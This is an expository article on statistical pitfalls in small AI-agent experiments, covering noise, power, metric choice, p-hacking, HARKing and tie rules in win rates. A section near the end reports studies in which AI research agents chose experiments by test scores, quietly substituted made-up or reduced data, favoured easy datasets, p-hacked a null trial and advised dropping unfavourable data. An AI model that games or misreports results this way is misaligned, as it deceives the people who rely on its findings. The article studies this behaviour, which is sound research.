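# Pre-specification and metric choice in small controlled experiments of AI agents

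## What a small experiment on AI agents measures

Pre-specification means fixing an experiment's hypotheses, metrics and analysis before anyone has seen the results. Clinical trials have long required researchers to register these choices, and psychology adopted the practice after many of its published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts this history. The same concern now arises with small controlled experiments on AI agents, where a researcher runs two or more versions of an agent on a few dozen tasks to learn which does better. Researchers can usually score the results in several defensible ways, and the winner may depend on which they choose.

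### Agents, arms and runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps: it reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and chooses its next action. To do this, the model needs a scaffold (many researchers write "harness"), which is the prompts, tools and control code around it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold. The definition should also include the budget, since an agent with twice the steps or twice the money is in effect a different agent. An experiment therefore compares agent configurations, each made up of a model, its scaffold and its budget.

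Scaffolds can make a large difference to cost. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave several agents the same job of improving a program that predicts flight delays. They put the cost with the same model at $0.08 per run through a scaffold called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code.

An arm is one of the conditions being compared, such as the agent with a memory component or the agent without it. A task is a piece of work with a way to score it, and a run is one attempt at a task by one configuration. Repeated runs of the same task can end differently. In ordinary software, a researcher can control this with a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and makes it reproduce the same "random" choices each time. This often fails with agents. In the flight-delay study, the seed only labeled each run because the code never used it.

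Turning down the model's own randomness does not solve the problem either. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of a software-repair benchmark, at two settings of temperature (the control for how much chance enters the choice of each next word). The share of tasks solved in a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced identical text for 93 tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. Then one run searched a single file and ended with a broken patch, while the other searched the whole directory and ended with a correct fix.

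### Why the experiments are small

Agent runs are expensive by the standards of language-model testing, because an agent may call the model dozens of times before it stops. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 depending on the model, or roughly $1.40 to $1.90 a run. One pass over the 54 tasks of Commit0 cost $674 with the most expensive model, or more than $12 a run. An experiment with two arms, 40 tasks and five repeats needs 400 runs, which would cost about $600 to $5,000 at those prices. A team that is still changing its agent pays again after each change. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

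Time is also a constraint. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents that try to improve machine-learning code, using 18 tasks and three rounds, with one shared model and a limit of 100 steps. That made 324 runs, each taking up to a few days.

Tasks with a reliable answer key are also scarce. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 731 tasks of a widely used coding benchmark, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the work, and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 141 of those tasks, the hidden tests checked for something that was not in the instructions, so a correct solution could fail.

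This problem is worse in bug-finding, because nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used as its answer key the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched that list. But a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it examined as real bugs, so most of the apparent errors came from gaps in the key. *PROBE* estimates that even a perfect bug-finder would have scored only 26 to 47%.

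One way around this is to plant the bugs. For *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent insert faults into six real Java projects and kept only the cases in which an existing test exposed the new fault. The 1,300 cases cost about $16,500 to build. In blinded comparisons, two language models had difficulty telling the planted bugs from historical ones, which is some evidence that the planted bugs are realistic. The evidence would be stronger if experienced developers had made the comparisons.

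### From task to table

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a memory component helps an agent find bugs. The researcher takes a few dozen working code files, plants a known number of bugs in each, and keeps a list of them as the answer key. Agent A has a model, a file viewer and a fixed allowance of tokens. Agent B has the same model, file viewer and allowance, plus a notes file that it can write to and reread. Each agent gets each file in a fresh environment, with the same instruction to list every bug it can find, giving the line and a short description.

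When a run ends, the researcher compares the agent's list with the key under a matching rule. A report that points to a planted bug is a hit, any other report is a false alarm, and a planted bug missing from the list is a miss. Some false alarms may be real bugs that were already in the file, so planting bugs reduces the trouble with answer keys but does not remove it. The researcher then logs each run as one row, with columns for the file, the arm, the repeat number, the hits, the false alarms, the misses, the money spent and whether the agent finished within its allowance.

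To draw a conclusion from the log, the researcher needs a metric, a rule that turns the outcomes of runs into a number. The researcher could compute at least four different metrics from the same rows.

| Metric | Calculation from the log | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of runs that meet a set bar, such as a hit on every planted bug in the file | How often the agent does the whole job |
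| Win rate | Share of head-to-head comparisons, here file by file, that one agent wins under a stated rule for ties | How often one agent beats the other |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of reports that are hits) and recall (share of planted bugs that the agent reports) | The balance between false alarms and misses |
| Cost per success | Total spending divided by the number of successful runs | The price of a finished job |

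Each metric also depends on the detailed rules for calculating it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that review code, reports a detection rate of 71.9% for its best agent, counting only bugs among the agent's top five findings. The same agent's rate could be higher, but not lower, if the top ten findings counted.

Sometimes the choice of metric hardly matters. Zou and colleagues scored their 324 runs by average improvement and by win rate, and the same two agents led on both, with 0.193 and 0.192 on improvement and 58.5% and 57.4% on wins. The choice matters more in the bug-finding study by Paina and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort recovered the largest share of the reference bugs, 20.8% against 15.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but DeepSeek had the higher F1, 10.5% against 10.2%. DeepSeek's run cost $73 and Sol's cost $1,185. Because of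 the cost, the researchers ran each configuration only once, so the 0.3-point gap in F1 could easily be due to chance.

### Noise, intervals and power

Sampling noise is the part of a result that comes from which tasks the researcher happened to pick and how the runs happened to go. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the result that reflects this noise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times.

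The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of tasks. In the repaired benchmark of Dan and colleagues, the small model Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2% of 642 tasks, with an interval from 84.4 to 89.6%. It solved 52.9% of a subset of 51 hard tasks, for which the same formula gives an interval from about 40 to 66%. Intervals that wide are normal with a few dozen tasks.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the arms were equally good. Many researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. The p-value is not the probability that the arms are equal, and a high one does not establish that they are, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

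That last possibility depends on statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. At the typical noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a gain of two percentage points with that power takes about 9 passes over all 500 tasks for each agent. A gain of one point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed.

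Small experiments often include too few runs to compare agents reliably. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, then worked out what a researcher with only three runs of each would have concluded. When they compared two agents on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran its configurations on shared tasks but, after correcting for multiple comparisons, could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 0.115 to 0.266 from single runs.

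A researcher can recover some precision for free by running both arms on the same tasks and comparing them in pairs. Some files are hard for any agent and some are easy, and this shared difficulty drops out when one subtracts agent B's score from agent A's on each file. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the variance of the average difference over $n$ tasks:

$$V_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

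Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two agents' scores across tasks, and the correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the scores rise and fall together. An analysis that treats the arms as unrelated omits the last term. If both agents have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and their scores correlate at 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the mean difference from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $\sigma^2/n$, the same reduction as doubling the number of files without pairing.

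Pairing helps only if both agents face the same task in every respect that could affect the result. In one of Jarmak's own designs, one arm worked on a transformed copy of the code while the other worked on the original. She treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed even though their labels matched. Krishnamachari adds that the order of runs should be random, because a hosted model or a busy machine can behave differently at different times of day.

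Ten planted bugs in one file are not ten independent observations, because a single run that goes wrong early may miss them all. Krishnamachari advises reducing each independent unit to one number before calculating any interval. In the bug-finding experiment, that unit is the file, and counting each bug separately will make the intervals far too narrow.

### Estimands and planned claims

An estimand is the exact quantity an experiment sets out to estimate, including which arms, tasks and outcome it covers and how the results are averaged. "Does memory help?" is not yet an estimand. *New Report* (2026), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduces a statistical guide to AI evaluation, separates two quantities that researchers often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which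 is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the test questions are only a sample of that population, so two models may differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. The bug-finding researcher has to choose whether to make a claim about these few dozen files or about files like them, and most readers will assume the broader claim.

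The estimand also has to specify how to handle runs that go wrong. Ten of the 312 runs in the main flight-delay comparison broke the task's data rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding these ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread between the agents' averages. The exclusion rule therefore matters much more to a researcher interested in the best achievable program than to one interested in averages.

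Once the estimand is clear, the researcher can name in advance one primary metric that will decide the main claim. Secondary metrics, also named in advance, supply context. Krishnamachari recommends including cost among them and reporting them all, whether or not they favor the new method. If F1 is the primary metric in the bug-finding experiment, a lead in win rate is worth reporting, but the main claim still fails if the F1 result does not support it.

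A confirmatory analysis tests a claim that the researcher fixed before seeing the results. An exploratory analysis looks through the results for claims worth testing later. Both are legitimate, but a reader may conclude less from an exploratory result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label each of their results accordingly. They had planned to measure the effect of a larger model, which did raise scores. They also noticed that one agent gained more than twice as much from the larger model as either of the others, with a p-value of 0.002 for the differences taken together, but they still labelled that pattern exploratory. When they rescored the same programs on flights from a later year, the agent's advantage was in the same direction but could no longer be distinguished from noise.

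### Performance and behaviour

The bug-finding experiment compares agents' performance by scoring them against an answer key. Other studies are behavioural experiments, in which researchers give a model an economic game or a moral dilemma and study the pattern of its responses, much as a psychologist would with human volunteers. There is often no correct answer to score against. Vaccaro's case for pre-registration, which means recording the plan in a time-stamped document that others can check, concerns these behavioural studies. She argues that researchers can easily search for a pleasing result because trials are very cheap and many choices of prompt, model, settings and outcome are defensible. She considers performance benchmarks less exposed to this problem because their test sets and metrics are fixed.

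That holds for a large public benchmark, but much less well for a small bug-finding experiment, where the same person picks the files, plants the bugs, writes the matching rule and chooses among the four metrics. Each run costs several dollars, which discourages trying many versions of the experiment, but rescoring a finished log under another metric costs almost nothing.

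## How choosing a metric or an explanation after the results misleads

Suppose the notes file in the bug-finding experiment is useless, so agents A and B would score the same on every metric over an unlimited number of files. The researcher, who does not know this, runs each agent once on 40 files and computes all four metrics from the log. Each agent finds every planted bug in 12 of the 40 files. The average F1 scores differ by less than 0.01, and agent B costs slightly more per success. But B scores higher than A on 21 of the 30 files where their scores differ, a win rate of 70% excluding ties. If each agent were equally likely to win any such file, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.043).

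The researcher puts the win rate in the abstract and moves the other three metrics to an appendix. Win rate is a defensible choice because it compares the agents in pairs on the same files. But if B had come out ahead on F1 instead, the researcher could have argued just as well that F1 is the better metric because it penalizes false alarms. To explain the result, the researcher reads B's transcripts, finds one in which the agent wrote down a suspicious line and came back to it later, and concludes that memory stops the agent from losing track of leads. The claim that memory helps is false, even though every number in the paper is correct.

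Honest researchers can make these errors. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, attribute them to ambiguity about the best analysis combined with the desire for a significant result. Krishnamachari describes a common mistake among students, who report many metrics and then emphasize whichever looks best. A researcher who computes only one metric can still use the results to choose it, for example by scrolling through the log, noticing that B is ahead on many files, and then calculating the win rate.

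### How often chance produces a winner

A false positive is a significant result with no real difference behind it. When the arms are equal, a test at the 5% level gives one in 5% of experiments. With $k$ independent metrics, the chance that none of them gives a false positive is $0.95^k$, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^k$$

If the metrics are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 18.5% with four metrics and 22.6% with five. These figures include false positives in which the old agent seems better. For a researcher who would publish only a win for the new agent, the chance of a false win is about 12% with five metrics, compared with 2.5% with one metric chosen in advance.

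Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated researchers who try 3, 5 or 10 outcome measures and report a significant one. With ten uncorrelated measures, the false-positive rate rose to about 40%, which matches the formula 1 − 0.95^10. Increasing the sample from 30 to 300 observations per group did not lower the rate, because each test has a 5% false-positive rate at any sample size.

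Metrics computed from the same log are rarely independent. Success rate and F1 both rise when an agent finds more bugs, so a lucky set of runs raises both. If their correlation were 1, they would always agree on which agent is ahead and by how many standard errors, so checking the second would add no risk of a false positive. At any lower correlation, each metric has some noise of its own, so checking the second gives the researcher another, partly independent chance of a lucky result. The formula above does not apply to correlated metrics. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the general version, which is one minus the probability that all $k$ test statistics stay below the cutoff.

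Simmons and colleagues simulated the correlated case. They generated 15,000 random datasets, each with two groups of 20 and no real difference between them, then tested two measures with a correlation of 0.5 and also the average of the two. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of the datasets, nearly double the nominal rate. The rate reached 60.7% when the simulated researcher could also add observations after a nonsignificant result, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions.

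### How much the gain is exaggerated

Choosing the better of two metrics also makes the reported difference too large on average, whether or not it is significant. The standard error of a result is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors to each side. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the observed advantage of agent B on two metrics, each divided by its own standard error, and suppose that the true advantage is zero on both. The larger of the two equals their average plus half the gap between them:

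$$\max(D_1,D_2)=\frac{D_1+D_2}{2}+\frac{|D_1-D_2|}{2}$$

The average is zero in expectation, but the gap is always positive or zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the metrics have correlation $r$, the difference $D_1-D_2$ has variance $2(1-r)$, and the expected size of the gap is $2\sqrt{(1-r)/\pi}$. Half of that is the inflation:

$$E[\max(D_1,D_2)]=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

At $r=0.5$, choosing the better of the two metrics after seeing the results inflates the measured advantage by 0.40 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 5 percentage points, a useless component will seem to add 2 points on average. The inflation is also 0.40 standard errors for a component with a real advantage, if that advantage is the same number of standard errors on both metrics.

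The table extends the calculation to more metrics, assuming that every pair has the same correlation. The inflation is in standard errors.

| Metrics tried | Chance of a false positive if independent | Inflation if independent | Inflation at $r=0.5$ | Inflation at $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
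| 10 | 40.1% | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |

The inflation is proportional to the square root of $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between metrics, so it shrinks slowly as the metrics become more alike. At a correlation of 0.9, it is still about a third of what it would be with independent metrics. Using more files reduces the inflation, although it doesn't reduce the false-positive rate. Four times as many files halve the standard error, which also halves the inflation in percentage points.

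### p-hacking, HARKing, outcome switching and post hoc attribution

Researchers use several overlapping terms for choices made after seeing the results. One of them, "p-hacking", covers the choice of win rate in the imagined experiment. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) explain in *False-Positive Citations* that they used the term to mean running many analyses on the same data and reporting only the significant ones. The researcher keeps the claim fixed ("memory helps") and varies the analysis until the data seem to support it. Vaccaro's catalogue of such choices includes a version specific to agents, in which a researcher tests accuracy, win rate, rubric scores and other metrics and reports the best.

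In their 2011 paper, Simmons and colleagues used such choices to get an impossible result from real participants. They reported that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). They then gave the full account. They had tested 34 students rather than the 20 first reported, dropped a third song, collected about a dozen other measures, and checked the result after every ten or so participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

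HARKing stands for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. The researcher in the example would be HARKing if the paper's introduction said, "We hypothesized that memory would help the agent win more files." Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish HARKing, which fits the hypothesis to the data, from p-hacking, which fits the data to the hypothesis. They admit that the distinction is unclear when a researcher tries several outcome measures. The choice looks like p-hacking if all the measures represent the same idea, and like HARKing if each represents a different one.

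HARKing can also be an honest mistake, because people who know a result easily come to believe that they expected it. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about studies that compare statistical and machine-learning methods, which closely resemble agent experiments. After surveying 115 biostatistics articles, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues argue that most such studies are exploratory, even when their presentation suggests a confirmatory test.

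Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the twelve harms that Kerr attributed to HARKing. An explanation is no less likely to be true because someone thought of it late. But if the researcher would have found some explanation for whatever the log contained, this explanation's fit with the log is very weak evidence for it. A reader who believes the explanation came first will give it too much credit.

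Outcome switching means replacing the planned primary metric with another after seeing the results. Readers can detect it only if the plan was recorded. Medicine has such records. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence) in which 46.8% of publications had major changes in their outcomes from the earlier protocol. Most machine-learning papers have no protocol to compare with.

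McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked indirectly for selective reporting in papers that use machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. The natural outcomes to report in such papers are accuracy and speed compared with a standard solver. In 76 papers the machine-learning method was supposedly faster or needed less computation, and 61 of them (80%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract. They also sampled 60 papers on a method that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of those (8%) gave the comparison in the abstract, and 7 gave it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, not proof. The two groups of papers use different methods, and researchers working on the slower one may have had aims other than speed. Still, the gap between 80% and 8% is hard to explain without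 some tendency to leave out unfavorable outcomes.

Post hoc attribution, or choosing the cause of a result after seeing it, can mislead even when the gain is real. Suppose a new agent differs from the old one by having a notes file, a longer prompt and a rule for retrying failed commands. It does better, and the researcher credits the notes file because that is the new idea in the paper. The experiment supports this explanation no more than it supports the other two. To separate the effects, the researcher would need further arms that each leave out one component. If only the notes file differed, a real gain would have to come from it, but the researcher still wouldn't know why it helped. Writing notes may help because the agent remembers more, or just because it reads the code a second time before writing them.

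*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a study in which two coding agents analyzed data on a social-science hypothesis, with 20 runs per condition. In one condition, the agents were told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. Yet the first agent's written verdict on the hypothesis flipped. Fixing only the metric in advance would not have prevented this, because the agent drew a different conclusion from similar estimates.

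### A robustness check chosen from 2,430 results

Researchers often repeat a finding under several conditions, such as with three different models, to reassure readers. This robustness check is good evidence if they report every condition they tried. A simulation by Vaccaro shows how it can mislead when they report only some of them.

She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. In a typical test with people, a participant who first considers a high number then guesses a quantity higher than someone who considered a low one. Vaccaro ran every combination of six choices that a researcher might reasonably make:

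- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three system prompts, which gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive or did neither
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor, which she calls comparative, embedded and incidental
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, which either kept or excluded them

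Multiplying these gives 2,430 specifications, each producing one anchoring index. An index of zero means no anchoring, and a positive value means the anchor pulled the estimates toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' values ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

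Vaccaro points out that a researcher could also pick three models from different families that all show the effect and present them as consistent evidence across architectures, which she calls an "illusion of robustness". A researcher can pick three of the simulation's nine models in 84 ways, and the other five choices have 270 combinations, so there are 22,680 possible three-model tables.

Suppose a researcher tests a useless memory component with six models, and each model is independently as likely to do slightly better with it as slightly worse. The chance that at least three models do better is 66%, and the researcher could then report only three that improved. If the researcher had named three models in advance, the chance that all three would do better would be 12.5%. The published table of three improvements would look the same in both cases.

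The spread in Vaccaro's results does not measure how much error such choices cause, because some of it probably reflects real differences. Models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and a distant anchor may work differently from a close one. She describes the simulation as illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Of the choices she varied, a researcher can change only the outlier rule without new runs, whereas with agents the main temptation is to rescore existing runs.

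### When an AI system chooses the metric

AI systems now carry out research and choose what to report, and researchers can test those choices under controlled conditions more easily than they can test people's. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 are open-source systems that take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined whether these two systems would report whichever of two metrics looked better.

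For a fair test, neither metric could be the obvious choice. Luo and colleagues invented a task in which a program has to accept or reject sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. They then defined two versions of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each sequence $i$ a weight $C_i$ equal to the number of different shapes in it:

$$\text{shape-weighted accuracy}=\frac{\sum_i C_i\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer } i \text{ is correct})}{\sum_i C_i}$$

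Color-weighted accuracy does the same with the number of different colors. On clean data the two metrics hardly differ, and a simple baseline program scored about 95.2% on both. To make them disagree, the researchers mislabeled 30% of the test sequences with the most shapes. This lowered shape-weighted accuracy more, and the baseline scored 68.0% on it against 71.5% on color-weighted accuracy. In another version, they mislabeled 30% of the sequences with the most colors. This lowered color-weighted accuracy more, to 61.6% against 66.6% for shape-weighted accuracy.

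They also varied which metric the instructions listed first and ran each system ten times in each of the four settings. The table shows how many runs reported each metric.

| Listed first | Metric with the higher score | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Color | Shape only 10 | Both 5, shape only 2, neither 3 |
| Shape | Shape | Shape only 10 | Both 4, neither 6 |
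| Color | Color | Both 10 | Both 6, neither 4 |
| Color | Shape | Both 7, shape only 3 | Both 7, neither 3 |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the metric with the better score. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. According to its logs, it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and used others, such as F1 or training loss. With only ten runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed an occasional tendency to pick the better score.

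Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depends on word order, which is arbitrary, but this does not bias the results upward, because the inflation calculated above arises only when the choice depends on the scores. However, someone who wanted a good result could still run the system twice, with the metrics in a different order each time, and keep the paper with the better result.

The same researchers did find selection by results in how the systems choose between experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a program on training data, compare versions on validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. If they use test scores to choose between versions, the winner's test score is too high for the same reason that the better of two metrics is. With five equally good versions and independent noise, it is too high by 1.16 standard errors on average, as in the table above.

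Luo and colleagues selected five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, so that training, validation and test scores all ranked the five in the same order. They had each system's internal scoring mechanism choose the best candidate. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and repeated the selection. A mechanism that did not use test scores would have chosen the same candidates as before. Each system made 200 choices per condition.

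Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the top candidate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and its rate of choosing the bottom one rose from 1% to 10%. The AI Scientist v2 changed much more, from 82% to 31.5% for the top candidate and from 0% to 49% for the bottom one. The paper's significance tests treat the 200 choices as independent, but they are ten repeats on each of 20 projects, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. This matters little for The AI Scientist v2 because its shift is so large.

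In one further test, neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory secretly used test data for training, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution. In another, the systems chose among 20 datasets of varying difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous scores and 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list.

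These faults are hard to detect from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects for each type of fault, half of which had the fault, and asked it to identify the faulty ones. Its accuracy was 51.4% when it saw only the papers, about as good as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

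The systems in that study are now old, and the instructions named the two metrics. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave newer agents much more freedom to analyze a simulated trial of an employment program. The trial had 2,000 participants, and the program had no effect on any outcome. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents could explore the data and choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the analysis, but they had to deliver a "compelling, defensible finding". Four frontier agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

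By the earlier formula, eighteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive in 60% of datasets. The choice of outcome alone could therefore account for much of this, and the freedom to change the sample and the analysis could account for the rest. The request for something compelling also encouraged the agents to search. Agents that had to test one named outcome would have had far fewer chances of a false positive.

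Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but the correction failed because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count. Gunsilius and colleagues checked for selection by rerunning an agent on random parts of a dataset and recording whether it chose the same analysis again. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, chose the same analysis consistently on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage.

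Similar behavior has appeared in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. In some sessions, the agent recommended ways to reach a positive result, such as removing data from unfavorable days. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

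## Win rate and what it leaves out

In the imagined bug-finding experiment, agent B had a win rate of 70% because the researcher left out the ten files on which the agents tied. Agent B won on 21 of the 40 files, which is 52.5%. If each tie counts as half a win, its rate is 65%. All three are legitimate win rates, and a reader who sees one of them without the number of ties can't work out the other two.

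### From two agents to a pool

With more than two agents, researchers often pool the head-to-head comparisons, so that each agent's win rate covers all its opponents. Zou and colleagues do this in FML-bench with the formula

$$\mathrm{WR}(A)=\frac{1}{(K-1)N}\sum_{B\neq A}\;\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[A\succ_t B]$$

Here $K$ is the number of agents and $N$ is the number of tasks. The term $\mathbf{1}[A\succ_t B]$ equals 1 if agent $A$ has a strictly better raw score than agent $B$ on task $t$, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum counts $A$'s wins over one opponent, and the outer sum adds those counts over all opponents. Dividing by $(K-1)N$, the largest number of wins $A$ could have, turns the count into a share. With two agents, the formula gives the share of tasks $A$ wins.

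This formula counts a tie as a win for neither agent, so the rates in a pool average less than 50% whenever there are ties. A reader can use that average to estimate the share of ties when a paper doesn't report it. In a version of the FML-bench comparison with seven agents, the published rates average 48.9%, so about 2% of comparisons (100% minus twice 48.9%) were ties.

When agents run each task more than once, the win rate can depend on whether their average or best runs are compared. The two leading agents in FML-bench were The AI Scientist v2, which searches a branching tree of program versions, and Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Each ran every task three times. Autoresearch wins nine of the 18 tasks, loses eight and ties one on average, but wins ten and loses eight when the best runs are compared. The outcome changes on four tasks.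 On one of them, which involves learning new material without forgetting the old, Autoresearch has the larger average improvement (0.375 against 0.349), but The AI Scientist v2 has the larger improvement in its best run (0.727 against 0.641).

### What decides a win

In FML-bench, each agent works on the task alone and wins if its test score is better than another agent's. The researcher can therefore recount the wins from the log under a different rule.

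Agents that play chess or bargain with each other compete directly, and the rules of the game decide who wins. Each result depends on both players, so an agent that has found one opponent's weakness may still lose to everyone else. The side that moves first may also have an advantage, so the agents should swap sides and play again. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and there is often no finer score to compare.

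Open-ended work such as a summary may have neither a reliable score nor a set of rules, so a person or a language model picks the better of two outputs. This kind of win is an opinion, and the same judge may choose differently another time.

### Counting ties

Suppose agent A wins 12 of 20 tasks, ties 5 and loses 3. The three common tie rules give very different win rates.

| Tie rule | Calculation for agent A | Agent A | Agent B |
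|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a win for neither | 12 / 20 | 60% | 15% |
| A tie is half a win for each | (12 + 2.5) / 20 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Ties are left out | 12 / 15 | 80% | 20% |

Zou and colleagues use the first rule. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025), which compares systems that look up teaching material, uses the second rule, which is also how chess tournaments score draws. The third rule measures only how often an agent wins when the two differ. An agent with 4 wins, 15 ties and 1 loss also scores 80% under it, although the agents performed the same on three quarters of the tasks.

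To test whether agent A is really better, a researcher can use the sign test, which considers only the tasks that have a winner. If the agents are equally good, each of those 15 tasks is like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 12 or more wins for agent A is

$$\frac{\binom{15}{12}+\binom{15}{13}+\binom{15}{14}+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}}=\frac{576}{32{,}768}\approx 0.018$$

Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in agent B's favor gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.035. The coin-toss model requires independent tasks, so a task that each agent attempted five times still counts once. Ties contribute nothing to the test, so a researcher who expects many will need more tasks.

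When some tasks end in ties, 50% is the wrong null hypothesis for a win rate, because equally good agents would each win less than half the tasks. If a quarter of the tasks are ties, as in the first row of the table, equal agents would win 37.5% each. Testing agent A's 12 wins in 20 (60%) against 50% gives p = 0.50, so there seems to be no evidence that agent A is better. The same mistake can also make equal agents look different. If two agents win five tasks each and tie on the other ten, testing 5 wins in 20 against 50% gives p = 0.041 for either agent, so each would seem significantly worse than the other.

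The number of ties can depend on how scores are rounded. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested CAR, a system that develops research ideas from published papers, against six other agents on eight FML-bench tasks. They rounded their own scores to three decimals, as in the benchmark's published scores, so that extra digits could not break a tie. After rounding, 4 of the 168 pairs of scores were ties, as were 6 of 189 on BioXArena, a set of biomedical tasks. They counted a tie as a win for neither side.

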